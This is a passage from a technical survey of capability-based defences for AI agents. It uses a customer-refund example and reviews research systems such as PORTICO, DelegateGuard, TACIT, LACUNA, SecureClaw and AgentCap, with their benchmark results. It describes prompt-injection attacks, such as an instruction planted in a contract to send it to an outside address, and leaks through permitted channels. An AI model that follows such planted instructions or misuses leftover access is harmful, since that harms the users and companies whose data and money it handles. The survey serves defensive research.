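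Only the billing service can verify its macaroons, because verification needs K, and anyone with K could create tokens. In return, macaroons are fast. A Python prototype took 16 microseconds to create one and 96 to verify one.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. In a presentation on using macaroons with OAuth, the common standard for giving applications limited access, Madden (2024) lists "No standard" among the reasons not to use macaroons. Semgrep proposes that agents request tokens for particular tasks and narrow them for other agents, using macaroons or Biscuit, a similar format that uses public-key signatures. In the middle phase of the proposed rollout, a call without a token falls back on the agent's general permissions, so until the final phase a steered agent could avoid a token's limits by leaving it out.

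### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Coding agents often need a file for one step and keep access to it for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built PORTICO, a program between the model and its tools that withdraws such permissions. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, and which events end each grant. In one test task, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another:

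1. The agent starts with handles for the first file, its test and the test command.
2. It requests the second file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and, from the next turn, offers handles for reading and writing the file. A request for some packaging notes fails because no rule covers them.
3. The agent edits the second file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant, removes the handles from the list of tools the model sees, and rejects any later call that uses them.

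PORTICO runs the tests itself. If the model writes that it has finished, or that it still needs the file, this changes nothing.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same turns but never withdrew them. PORTICO blocked all 10 attempts to reread a file after the grant had closed and all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, while the other version allowed them all. The outcome was the same in six cases where a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was told to reuse its old handle. These results follow from the designs, since a system that never revokes anything will accept old handles. They confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary use.

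The drawback, fewer completed tasks, is easier to generalize from. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist or an ordinary sandbox. With only its starting permissions and no way to request more, it completed about a fifth. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to grants that closed too early, contracts that gave no trusted way to reopen them, and models that didn't request access again. In the main test on real projects, every configuration, even the one with full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action. Revocation made no measurable difference in that test, as expected when nothing is trying to exploit the leftover access.

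### Permissions passed between agents

An agent that gives part of its work to another agent also has to give it some permissions. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that keeps a record of each grant. The record names the holder and the purpose, the kinds of data the agent may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation it may start. If a parent agent *p* creates a grant for a child *c*, the monitor requires

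data(c) ⊆ data(p), operations(c) ⊆ operations(p), destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p), depth(c) < depth(p),

and the child's purpose must fall within the parent's. When someone cancels a grant, every grant derived from it stops working, as it would behind a chain of forwarders.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent passes the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its contents to an outside web address. If the worker tries to follow it, the call fails because the worker is only permitted to send output to the reply to the user. The worker also can't create a helper that is allowed to use the address. If the user cancels the task while the worker is waiting, the worker can't send anything when it resumes.

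The researchers made 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three ways of planting instructions and three kinds of violation. Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's action in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Both models are small and old, and a newer one would probably attempt fewer, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model. In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard cut leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all 45 runs without an attack still completed their task.

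All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, whose permitted destination was a comment that outsiders could read, so the agent could put the secret there. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor that ignores a message's content will allow a comment containing a secret if it allows a harmless one.

A much simpler defence, a fixed list of allowed destinations, did as well as DelegateGuard on a set of 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the agent's permissions. Each allowed three leaks. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, blocking all of them while the fixed list permitted them all. In five of these, the worker acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. A filter that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak in the set of 26, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

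### Who writes the wrappers

A monitor can only enforce the grant it starts with. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one "convenience" web address to the main agent's grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded with the monitor's code unchanged. So it matters who decides what each wrapper or grant allows.

For refunds, the billing team should write the facets, because it knows which methods change an invoice and what they return. The support team knows the $50 policy, and the harness's developer knows how to get from a ticket to its invoice. Together they have to write and review perhaps twenty lines of code that work for all 10,000 invoices. If the billing system offers only an HTTP interface, somebody has to write an object that wraps it and holds the access key, though this may still be easier to get right than a filter on HTTP requests.

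Coding tasks vary much more, so contracts could take a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 of the study's controlled tasks and coding episodes, and that templates recovered 35 of 36 contract structures in a held-out test. But all of these tasks and cases came from the study's own collection. The study also didn't measure how long people take to write or review a contract, or whether two people would write the same one. Without those figures, it's unclear whether contracts would save a team more effort than they take.

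A model could write the contracts with little effort, but a prompt injection could then corrupt them too. DelegateGuard therefore bases the first grant on templates and, in a real deployment, on the organisation's policies and the user's confirmation.

Wrappers also tend to broaden over time. People notice missing access much sooner than excess access, so a series of reasonable fixes can leave the agent with far more access than it needs. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation before a grant gains a new external destination. A company could also require confirmation for new methods and higher limits, and let developers narrow a wrapper without confirmation.

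## Giving references to an agent that writes code

A wrapper like `refundOnly` is a live object in a program's memory, while a language model only produces text. An agent can still use the wrapper if the harness runs programs that the model writes. The harness puts the wrapper in a variable, and the model writes the variable's name:

```js
await invoice.refund(50);
```

The variable name `invoice` is safer than the number 204, even though both are just text. The running program looks up `invoice` among the few variables the harness gave it, whereas the billing service looks up 204 among all the company's invoices. If an injected instruction gets the model to write `invoice205`, the program stops with an error because no such variable exists.

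A program can also handle references that never appear in the model's text. If Ada's ticket covers three invoices, the model can write a loop over `ticket.invoices()` that refunds $10 on each. The loop takes each reference directly from the call's result, so the model can't miscopy an ID.

### Ada's refund, from ticket to payment

The harness shouldn't run the model's program in its own process, where the program might reach the billing service and its access key. It needs a sandbox, a separate environment that contains only what the harness puts there. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, describe Dynamic Workers, a sandbox that Cloudflare opened to its paying customers in 2026. It takes a program as text and runs it at once. For Ada's ticket, the harness could contain this code:

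```js
let worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": codeFromModel },
  env: { INVOICE: invoiceStub },
  globalOutbound: null,
});
await worker.getEntrypoint().myAgent();
```

The refund then takes six steps:

1. The harness finds invoice 204 in the company's record of the ticket and wraps it so that refunds can't exceed $50 in total. `invoiceStub` is a reference to this wrapper that works from inside the sandbox.
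2. The harness adds a description of the wrapper to the model's input, such as `interface Invoice { refund(amount: number): Promise<string> }`. The description carries no permission.
3. The model reads the ticket and writes a program whose function `myAgent` contains the line `return env.INVOICE.refund(50)`.
4. The harness loads the program into a new sandbox. The program's `env` holds one reference, and `globalOutbound: null` blocks access to the internet.
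5. The program calls `refund`. Cloudflare's software sends the call to the harness over Cap'n Web, and the wrapper checks the amount, deducts it from the budget and calls the billing service with the company's access key.
6. The program receives the text "refunded" and returns it. The harness adds it to the model's input and discards the sandbox.

Even if an attacker dictated the program word for word, the budget would stop the refunds at $50, no matter how many times the program called `refund`. The program couldn't use `env.BILLING`, because the harness put nothing under that name, and it couldn't send anything to the attacker's server with `fetch()`.

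Each sandbox is an isolate, an instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. Varda and colleagues say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. They estimate that it starts around 100 times faster and is 10 to 100 times more memory-efficient than a typical container, the sandbox most developers use for agents. Cloudflare sells the service, and the post doesn't give the measurements behind these figures.

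Speed affects security because developers are tempted to reuse a sandbox that is slow to start. If Ada's program leaves a reference to invoice 204 in a reused sandbox, the next customer's program might find it. At Cloudflare's announced price of $0.002 per program, which it waived during the test period, a fresh sandbox for each of 10,000 tickets would cost $20 plus processing time.

### A narrow wrapper or a filter on requests

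Dynamic Workers can also let a program make ordinary web requests. The developer sets `globalOutbound` to a function instead of `null`, and the function receives every request and can change it, block it or add an access key. As with a binding, the program can't read the key but can use it for any request the function allows.

Varda and colleagues argue that such a filter is harder to get right than a wrapper, because it must fully interpret every request to decide whether to allow it. Suppose the billing service accepts refunds as web requests, and the filter checks that the body contains invoice 204 and at most $50. The filter fails if the service also accepts an amount in the web address that overrides the one in the body, or if a header can switch the request to another merchant's account. It may also fail if the billing team later adds a new option. With the wrapper, the program supplies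 one number and the company's code writes the rest of the request, so the program cannot use the new option.

A filter that allows only requests exactly matching a single template would be about as safe as the wrapper, but the developer would more or less have written a wrapper that takes its arguments as HTTP. Varda and colleagues accept that web requests make sense when the model already knows a popular API from its training, or when the program needs a library built on one. They give no figures on how often developers make mistakes with either approach.

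### Code that still passes identifiers

Letting a model write code doesn't by itself narrow its permissions. Cloudflare calls the general technique Code Mode and promotes it largely for efficiency. Varda and colleagues say that turning a set of tools into a TypeScript API can cut the tokens (pieces of text) a model processes by 81%. Cloudflare's own server for agents exposes its entire API through two tools, one to search the API and one to run code against it. An agent that writes code for that server can still have very broad access.

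According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the harness connects each outside service to the sandbox through a connector, which keeps the service's credentials out of the sandbox. In the documentation's example, the model's program calls `github.list_pull_requests` with the names of an owner and a repository. The variable `github` is a reference to the whole connected service, so the program chooses the repository by name. A refund call in the same style would be `billing.refund({invoice_id: 204, amount: 50})`, which needs a check on the ID even in a sandbox. Developers can write their own connectors, so the company could offer `invoice.refund({amount: 50})` instead.

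Code Mode, which Cloudflare labels experimental, also lets a connector require human approval for a method. When the program reaches such a call, the runtime records the call and stops the program. After approval, the runtime reruns the program from the beginning in a new sandbox. Earlier calls return their recorded results instead of executing again, and then the approved call executes. If a call's method or arguments differ from the record, the run ends with an error, so a program can't get approval for $50 and then request $500.

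References create two problems for this scheme. The record of a pending call contains the connector, the method and the arguments, so a reviewer would see a refund of $50 but not which invoice it was for. The harness would have to add the invoice number to the approval screen. References are also lost when the sandbox is discarded, so the harness has to supply them again when the program resumes, perhaps a day later. If it makes the new reference from the wrong ticket, the approved call will still match the record but refund the wrong invoice.

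### Checking what a program does with its references

A sandbox determines which references a program holds, but it doesn't track the data the program moves between them. Suppose an agent has one reference for reading confidential contracts and another for sending text over the network. Both calls are allowed, so the sandbox won't stop the program from reading a contract and sending it to a stranger.

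Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, prevent this by checking the program before it runs. Their system, TACIT, requires the model to write in Scala 3, a language whose compiler works out the type of every value, such as text or a number. An experimental feature called capture checking adds a capture set to each type, listing the capabilities that a value of that type might use. For functions that take text and return nothing, the types look like this:

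| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | no capabilities (a pure function) |
| `String ->{net} Unit` | only `net` |
| `String ->{net, fs} Unit` | only `net` and `fs` |
| `String => Unit` | any capabilities |

If a function's capture set is *C* and the place where the program uses it allows the set *D*, the compiler basically requires

C ⊆ D.

This short program adapts an example from Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*:

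```scala
def notifyCustomer(net: Network^, fs: Filesystem^): Unit =
  def networkOnly(action: () ->{net} Unit) = action()
  networkOnly(() => net.send("hello"))                  // accepted
  networkOnly(() => net.send(fs.read("contract.txt")))  // rejected
```

The program holds references to both the file system and the network, but `networkOnly` accepts only actions that use nothing except the network. The second action has the capture set {net, fs}, which isn't a subset of {net}. The compiler rejects the whole program, so even the harmless first action doesn't run.

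TACIT uses this check to protect secrets. When the agent's program reads a protected file, it gets the text inside a container called `Classified`. The program can work on the text only by giving the container's `map` method a pure function:

```scala
val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
key.map(k => k.trim)      // accepted
key.map(k => println(k))  // rejected
```

`trim` removes spaces from the ends of the text, and the result goes into a new container. The second function would print the key. TACIT sends printed text back to the agent's model, which may run on another company's servers. Printing requires a capability, so the function isn't pure and the compiler rejects it. If the program prints the container itself, the model gets only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

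The agent can still get a summary of a confidential contract. Its program passes the container holding the contract to a second model the company trusts, perhaps one running on the company's own machines, and the summary comes back in a container too. The agent's own model plans the work without reading the contract, so instructions planted in the contract can't reach it that way.

### What safe mode forbids

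Ordinary Scala has features that let programmers override the compiler. Code from a model could use them to hide a capability, so TACIT compiles it in safe mode, which has six rules:

| Safe mode's rule | What the code could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | relabel a function that uses the network as pure |
| No features from the module `caps.unsafe` | bypass the tracking of capabilities |
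| No `@unchecked` annotations | turn off a check that would have failed |
| No reflection at run time | call methods by name, where the compiler can't follow |
| Capture checking and explicit nulls always on | use capabilities that no type records |
| Global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves | cause effects through a library that doesn't declare them |

Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because even dividing by zero can cause one. An exception raised while code is handling a secret might include the secret in its message, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can keep inside the container.

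TACIT also does some checks at run time instead of in the compiler. To access files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with a directory name, and TACIT's library rejects paths outside that directory. Because the program chooses the directory, the library has to check whether that directory is allowed, as an ID-checked method would.

### How well agents worked in Scala

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. Each model did all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in containers and once with the secrets as plain text.

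| Model | Trials exposing a secret, containers | Trials exposing a secret, plain text | Ordinary tasks completed, containers | Ordinary tasks completed, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 11 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The zeros are expected from the design, since the agent's model never had the secrets as plain text. The attacks in the paper try to persuade the model and don't look for holes in the compiler, so the zeros are weak evidence about how many holes there are. The last two columns are more informative because they show that the containers didn't stop agents from doing legitimate work with secret files. Sonnet's lower score with plain text may come from the setup. Odersky and colleagues note that Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

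They also adapted the AgentDojo tasks to TACIT. Over 1,926 attack trials with two models, one attack counted as successful. In that trial the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. Most text that an attacker could have written arrived in containers, so the agent's model didn't read it. The instructions for these tests warn the model that actions inside `map` take effect immediately, so the adapted methods apparently weren't all subject to the purity check. The result is therefore stronger evidence that hiding hostile text from the agent works than that capture checking does.

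Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, but the individual results differ widely. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

A separate experiment compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. All three models tested did better with Scala, for both airline and retail customers, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. At most 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools.

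The customer-service experiment shows that these models can write typed programs about as well as they make tool calls, an ability that a reference design for support agents would need. It doesn't test whether references make a support agent worse, because its Scala methods still take identifiers, as in `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`. The agent could name any reservation, as it could with ordinary tools.

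Someone also has to write the typed interfaces. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of Scala for the part all agents share, and a few hundred more for each customer-service domain.

### LACUNA and the scope of generated code

With Dynamic Workers, the developer lists the agent's references in `env`. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use the structure of the surrounding program instead. The developer writes a call to `agent` at the point where the program needs the model's help:

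```scala
withInvoice(ticket) { invoice =>
  agent[String]("Resolve Ada's complaint")
}
```

When the program reaches this call, the model writes Scala code for the task. LACUNA compiles the code as if the developer had written it at that point, so the code can use only what is in scope there. It can call `invoice.refund(50)`. If it uses `billing` and no variable of that name is in scope, the compiler rejects the code and sends the error to the model for another attempt.

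With capture checking on, the code also can't keep a reference for later. In an example from the paper, the program creates a capability called `io` that works inside one block. The compiler accepts code that reads a file through `io` and returns the text. It rejects code that returns a function for reading files through `io`, because that function would still work after the block ended. The forwarder from the previous section can be switched off at any time, for instance when Ada closes her ticket, but someone has to remember to do it. With capture checking, the permission ends automatically at a fixed point in the program.

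LACUNA also runs either all of the model's code or none of it. In another example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler finds the mistake before the code runs, so the balance doesn't change. An ordinary JavaScript program would have subtracted the 50 before detecting the mistake. LACUNA's guarantee covers only errors that the compiler can find. If the billing service stops responding during a refund, the code may still leave it half finished.

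Using the surrounding scope is convenient but risky. If the harness's developer left in scope a variable for the whole billing service, the model's code could use it, even though nobody decided to grant that access. An explicit list is easier to review. Zhao and colleagues say that the protection depends on how narrow a scope the developer provides, and that it doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a capability the task legitimately needs. In their version of the AgentDojo tests, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded.

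LACUNA did worse than ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. The paper's abstract calls this "on par", which is hard to accept given the 14-point gap. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a smaller gap, with 29.1% for LACUNA and 33.2% for tool calls, but it often failed to write valid Scala, and the compiler rejected 89% of its attempts on telecom tasks.

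LACUNA and TACIT both use Scala and come from largely the same group at EPFL, a Swiss university, but only TACIT matched tool calls on this benchmark. The studies used different models and domains, and LACUNA's models ran with reasoning turned off. Whether writing typed code makes an agent less capable probably depends on such details, so a company would have to test this with its own model and tasks.

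### What each design has to trust

Dynamic Workers restrict a program while it runs, and TACIT and LACUNA rely mainly on checks before it runs. Either way, some ordinary software has to work correctly:

| Part | Dynamic Workers | TACIT and LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | must keep the program away from the harness's memory and the network | neither requires one |
| Compiler | belongs to V8, and so to the isolate | must reject every program that uses a capability its types don't allow |
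| Library | must connect each reference to the right object | must declare correctly which capabilities its functions use |
| Wrapper | must enforce the $50 limit and return nothing broader | must do the same |

Varda and colleagues admit that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. They say Cloudflare installs V8's security fixes within hours, puts a second sandbox around the first, uses hardware features to separate memory, and scans code for malicious patterns. These layers should help, but they don't report how often any of the layers has stopped an attack.

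If a program escaped its isolate, it might reach everything in the harness, including a reference to the billing service. A company can limit this damage by creating the wrapper in a separate service, so that the harness for Ada's ticket holds only the reference to her invoice.

The Scala designs depend on a compiler feature that is still experimental. Pham and colleagues proved that the rules are sound for a small model of the language, and used Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs, to check every step. The proof doesn't cover the compiler's code or its libraries. Their paper also reports that `Try`, the standard Scala library type for storing either a result or an exception, had a signature that wrongly declared it pure. Reading the result can raise the stored exception again, which uses a capability. The paper doesn't report an attack that used this mistake, but it shows that people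 who know the system well can declare a function's effects incorrectly, and the compiler will accept the declaration.

A bigger gap is that the agent's code may be allowed to start programs outside Scala, such as Git, and the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover what those programs do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. They also exclude timing leaks, in which code reveals a secret by how long it takes to run.

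For Ada's refund, an isolate with one reference is probably enough, because the program has no confidential files that it could leak over a network connection. Capture checking is more useful for an agent that reads confidential contracts and also sends messages. A sandbox around the Scala program would limit the damage if the compiler or a library had a bug.

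## Giving references to an agent that only writes tool calls

Many agents never run a program and only write tool calls, one at a time. A tool call has to refer to Ada's invoice with a string, which the model could invent, copy from an earlier conversation, or take from an email that an attacker wrote.

Models sometimes name things that don't exist. *StateMirror* (2026) reports 9,595 calls in which coding agents relied on something that wasn't there. More than 85% involved a wrong assumption about the file system or the names available in Python. When agents recovered, they used a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens before a sound retry. In 30.3% of cases, the agents never retried. A missing file causes an error, but an invented invoice number can match another customer's invoice, in which case the refund goes through.

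### A table for each session

The harness can prevent this by giving the string a meaning only within one session. When Ada's ticket arrives, it creates a table that pairs the label `invoice#1` with the wrapper around invoice 204:

```js
const grants = new Map();   // a new table for each session
grants.set("invoice#1", refundWithin(invoice204, budget));

async function refundTool({ invoice, amount }) {
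  const target = grants.get(invoice);
  if (target === undefined) throw new Error("no such invoice in this session");
  return target.refund(amount);
}
```

A refund then takes four steps:

1. The harness adds a line to the model's input, such as "invoice#1: Ada's March invoice".
2. The model writes a call to `refund` with the arguments `invoice#1` and 50.
3. The harness looks up `invoice#1` in this session's table and finds the wrapper.
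4. The wrapper deducts $50 from the budget and pays.

If the model writes `invoice#2` or 205 instead, the call fails because the table has no such entry. Unix protects file descriptors in the same way. The model still produces only text, but that text can select only from what the harness has already granted.

The harness must choose the table based on which conversation the call came from. If the model supplied a session number instead, an injected instruction could change it.

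When several agents work together, each can have its own table, or they can share one that records who holds each entry. DelegateGuard, the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built, has a shared table and rejects any call that uses an entry the caller doesn't hold. To give a worker access, the main agent has to ask the monitor to create a new entry for the worker, because the worker can't use the main agent's identifier, even if it receives it in a message.

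The table also has to survive a restart, because the transcript will still contain `invoice#1`. The harness should save which invoice each label refers to, rebuild the wrappers from that record, and never reuse a label for another invoice.

### Why the table belongs in the harness

MCP connects the agent to the billing server, but it doesn't provide such a table. Earlier versions had sessions, but applications used them differently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one for as long as they were running. A server therefore couldn't rely on a session to keep data between calls, and the protocol has since dropped sessions.

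A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, now returns a handle like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that for servers that authenticate their callers, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and recommends checking the caller's authorization on every call, as in the ID-checked design.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each item under both the user's ID and the handle, and taking the user's ID from a verified token. Bob then can't use Ada's cart even if he has its handle. But the company's support sessions all run under one service account, so this check would let any session use another session's handle. The harness tracks which ticket each call belongs to, so it is the natural place to keep the table. The harness can replace `invoice#1` with 204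 just before it calls the billing server.

### The odds of guessing a handle

A server that doesn't authenticate its callers has to use bearer tokens, and these must be hard to guess. Suppose there are *N* live handles, each made of *k* random bits, and an attacker makes *q* guesses. There are 2^*k* possible strings, so a single guess hits a live handle with probability *N*/2^*k*. The chance that at least one guess hits is no more than the sum of the individual chances:

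P(hit) ≤ *qN* / 2^*k*

With a billion guesses, 10,000 live handles and 128 random bits, this is

10⁹ × 10⁴ / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^−26.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proves a bound of this form for its own random handles, assuming that a failed guess reveals nothing except the refusal. Alexander also recommends at least 128 random bits and suggests UUIDv4, a common format for random identifiers. UUIDv4 has only 122 random bits because the format fixes the other six, so the bound is 64 times larger than with 128, but at about 2 × 10^−24 it is still negligible.

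Invoice numbers, by contrast, are easy to guess. If the company's 10,000 invoices have numbers scattered between 1 and 100,000, a random guess has a 10% chance of matching a real invoice. Ten independent guesses find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Since the numbers provide practically no protection, the invoices' security depends entirely on the check.

In a session table, as in Cap'n Web's connection tables, an attacker gains nothing by guessing handles. The *N* in the formula should count only handles that would give the guesser something new, so here *N* is zero and the labels can be short and predictable.

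Short labels are also easier for a model to copy. Alexander mentions that a model can lose a handle by writing it slightly wrong, or because the handle disappears when the harness summarizes a long conversation to save space. He considers current models reliable at carrying identifiers but gives no measurements. With a session table, the harness can list the entries again after each summary. However, a mistyped `invoice#1` may match another entry in the same table, whereas a mistyped random handle almost certainly fails.

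The bound on guessing also doesn't cover leaked handles. Alexander expects handles to appear in chat logs, prompts for other agents and text that people copy and paste. An MCP server can also have tool arguments copied into HTTP headers, which network equipment can read, and the specification warns developers not to do this with tokens. Adding random bits doesn't protect a bearer handle once it leaks, but `invoice#1` is useless outside its session.

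### From "invoice 311" to a reference

So far the harness has had a record of which invoice the ticket is about. Suppose Ada now writes that invoice 311 was wrong too. The session has no entry for that invoice, so some code has to turn the number into a reference. There are several ways to do this, and what an attacker who controls the number can do depends heavily on which one is used.

The harness could add an entry `account#1` with a method `findInvoice(number)` that searches only Ada's invoices. If invoice 311 is hers, the harness wraps it, adds it to the table as `invoice#2` and returns that label. The method returns the same "not found" whether 311 belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so the agent can't learn which numbers are in use. An injected instruction could still make the agent choose any of Ada's invoices, which is more access than the session had before, so the new wrapper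 should share the ticket's $50 budget unless someone approves more. The harness must also take Ada's identity from her login and not from the "From" line of an email, which anyone can fake.

Alternatively, the harness could show Ada or an employee a list of her invoices and add the one that person clicks, so the model doesn't supply a number. MCP could support this because a server can answer a tool call with a request for input, such as a form, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer. That software must take the answer from the person, because otherwise the model would still be choosing the invoice. The form should also offer a list of choices, since typed text would be another name to look up. Asking takes time, and Ada's click shows only which invoice she means, not whether the company owes her money.

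The easiest method to write is a global `getInvoice(311)` that searches all 10,000 invoices. This brings back the ID check, though only in one function instead of in every method that takes an invoice.

| Method | What an attacker who controls the model's output can reach | What the company has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Search in Ada's account | Ada's invoices | which account belongs to this ticket |
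| Choice by a person | the invoices that person selects | who chooses, and from which list |
| Global lookup with a correct check | the invoices the check allows | the check |
| Global lookup without a check | all 10,000 invoices | |

The search seems best for routine tickets, because it needs no human and limits a mistake to one customer. The choice is better when picking the wrong invoice would be costly.

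Some designs instead derive the permission from the request that starts the task. In *PACE* (2026), software turns an authenticated request into a permission limited to a particular resource, budget and expiry time, and nothing the model writes can create or widen it. As with ToolFence, a support company would have to use its own ticket record, rather than the customer's message, as the request.

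### SecureClaw: handles that hide data

Ma and Schmid use random handles mainly to keep confidential data away from the model. In their example, an agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves it:

1. The agent reads the invoice through a trusted gateway. The gateway stores the real text and returns a handle, say `INV_42`, with a short summary such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday".
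2. The model plans with the summary and proposes sending `INV_42` to `approver@corp.com`.
3. The gateway adds the caller, the session and the invoice's version. A policy engine checks the complete request, and any approval it gives is valid only for that exact request.
4. A separate program, the executor, verifies that the approval matches, is recent and hasn't already served for another action. Only then does it replace the handle with the invoice and send the email.

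The stored record for each handle lists which caller and session may use it, when it expires, and where the executor may send the data.

The design assumes that the attacker controls the model and the software around it, but not the gateway, the data store, the policy engine or the executor. It also assumes that every outside action and sensitive read goes through these parts, and that the gateway can identify sensitive fields.

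The main tests used GPT-4o-mini. AgentLeak checks an agent's final answers, messages to other agents and shared memory for secrets. Agent Security Bench is another set of planted instructions.

| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded (629) | 31.48% | 0.64% |
| Agent Security Bench attacks that succeeded (2,000) | 91.65% | 0% |
| AgentLeak attacks that exposed a secret (496) | 93.95% | 3.23% |
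| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed (97) | 70.10% | 60.82% |

The agent completed 59 ordinary tasks instead of 68, a drop of about one in eight. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but the security results don't seem to depend on it. With GPT-5.6-Luna, 64.6% of the Agent Security Bench attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it.

A smaller test removed the handles and the approval step one at a time. Without the handles, secrets appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked cases. With the handles but no approval step, no secrets appeared. The handles therefore kept secrets out of the messages, but they can't determine which actions the agent may take. Ma and Schmid tested the approval step, which controls those actions, by attacking it with altered recipients, expired approvals and approvals from other sessions. The executor refused all 25 attacks and accepted all 4 legitimate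 requests.

The four AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded all used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the attacker chose the recipient or the request lacked context, and in the fourth, the agent changed the wrong object. A more specific policy could have blocked them, but someone would have to write it.

The summaries are another weak point, because they have to give the model some information to plan with. They replace email addresses and account numbers with tokens but keep up to 512 characters of each text field. Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of documents that differed in one secret. In 35 pairs the summaries differed too, including every pair where the secret was in the first 512 characters of free text. Their proof about guessing applies only to handles without summaries, but all their benchmark runs used summaries. When they made the gateway miss 1% of sensitive fields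 at random, 18 of 496 attacked cases exposed a protected value, and at 20% this rose to 85. Marking too many fields as sensitive did little harm.

Existing tools also can't interpret handles, so SecureClaw's trusted code converts tokens such as `EMAIL_REF_3` back into real values for them. In a separate set of runs, the agent completed 55 of the 97 ordinary tasks with this conversion and 45 without it. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which compares exact strings.

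### AgentCap: a token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, also describe their system as capability-based, but it works in a different order. The model first proposes an ordinary tool call and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then checks seven conditions:

- the system hasn't suspended the agent for suspicious behaviour;
- the tool is in the catalogue;
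- the protected arguments come from acceptable sources;
- the policy allows the declared purpose for this tool;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the session already has permission for any steps that must come first;
- the new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

If the call meets all seven conditions, the engine issues a signed token, and a gateway verifies it before passing the call to the tool. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The token is tied to the agent and session and can't authorize a different action.

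The rule about sources is the most useful one for refunds. The engine records where the agent has seen each value, and it rejects a protected argument whose value appears only in untrusted content, such as a stranger's comment on the ticket. The result for Ada's "invoice 311" depends on how the company labels her email. If the email counts as untrusted, the engine rejects the number even when the invoice is hers. If it counts as part of the task's instructions, the engine accepts the number even when the invoice is Bob's. ToolFence has the same problem with customers' requests.

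The trust score could also let an attacker block legitimate payments by provoking a single refusal. The score starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after each refusal or suspicious result, and rises by 1% of the remaining distance to 1 after each normal call. The bank policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. By these figures, one refusal at the start lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal calls before it can send money again.

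Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
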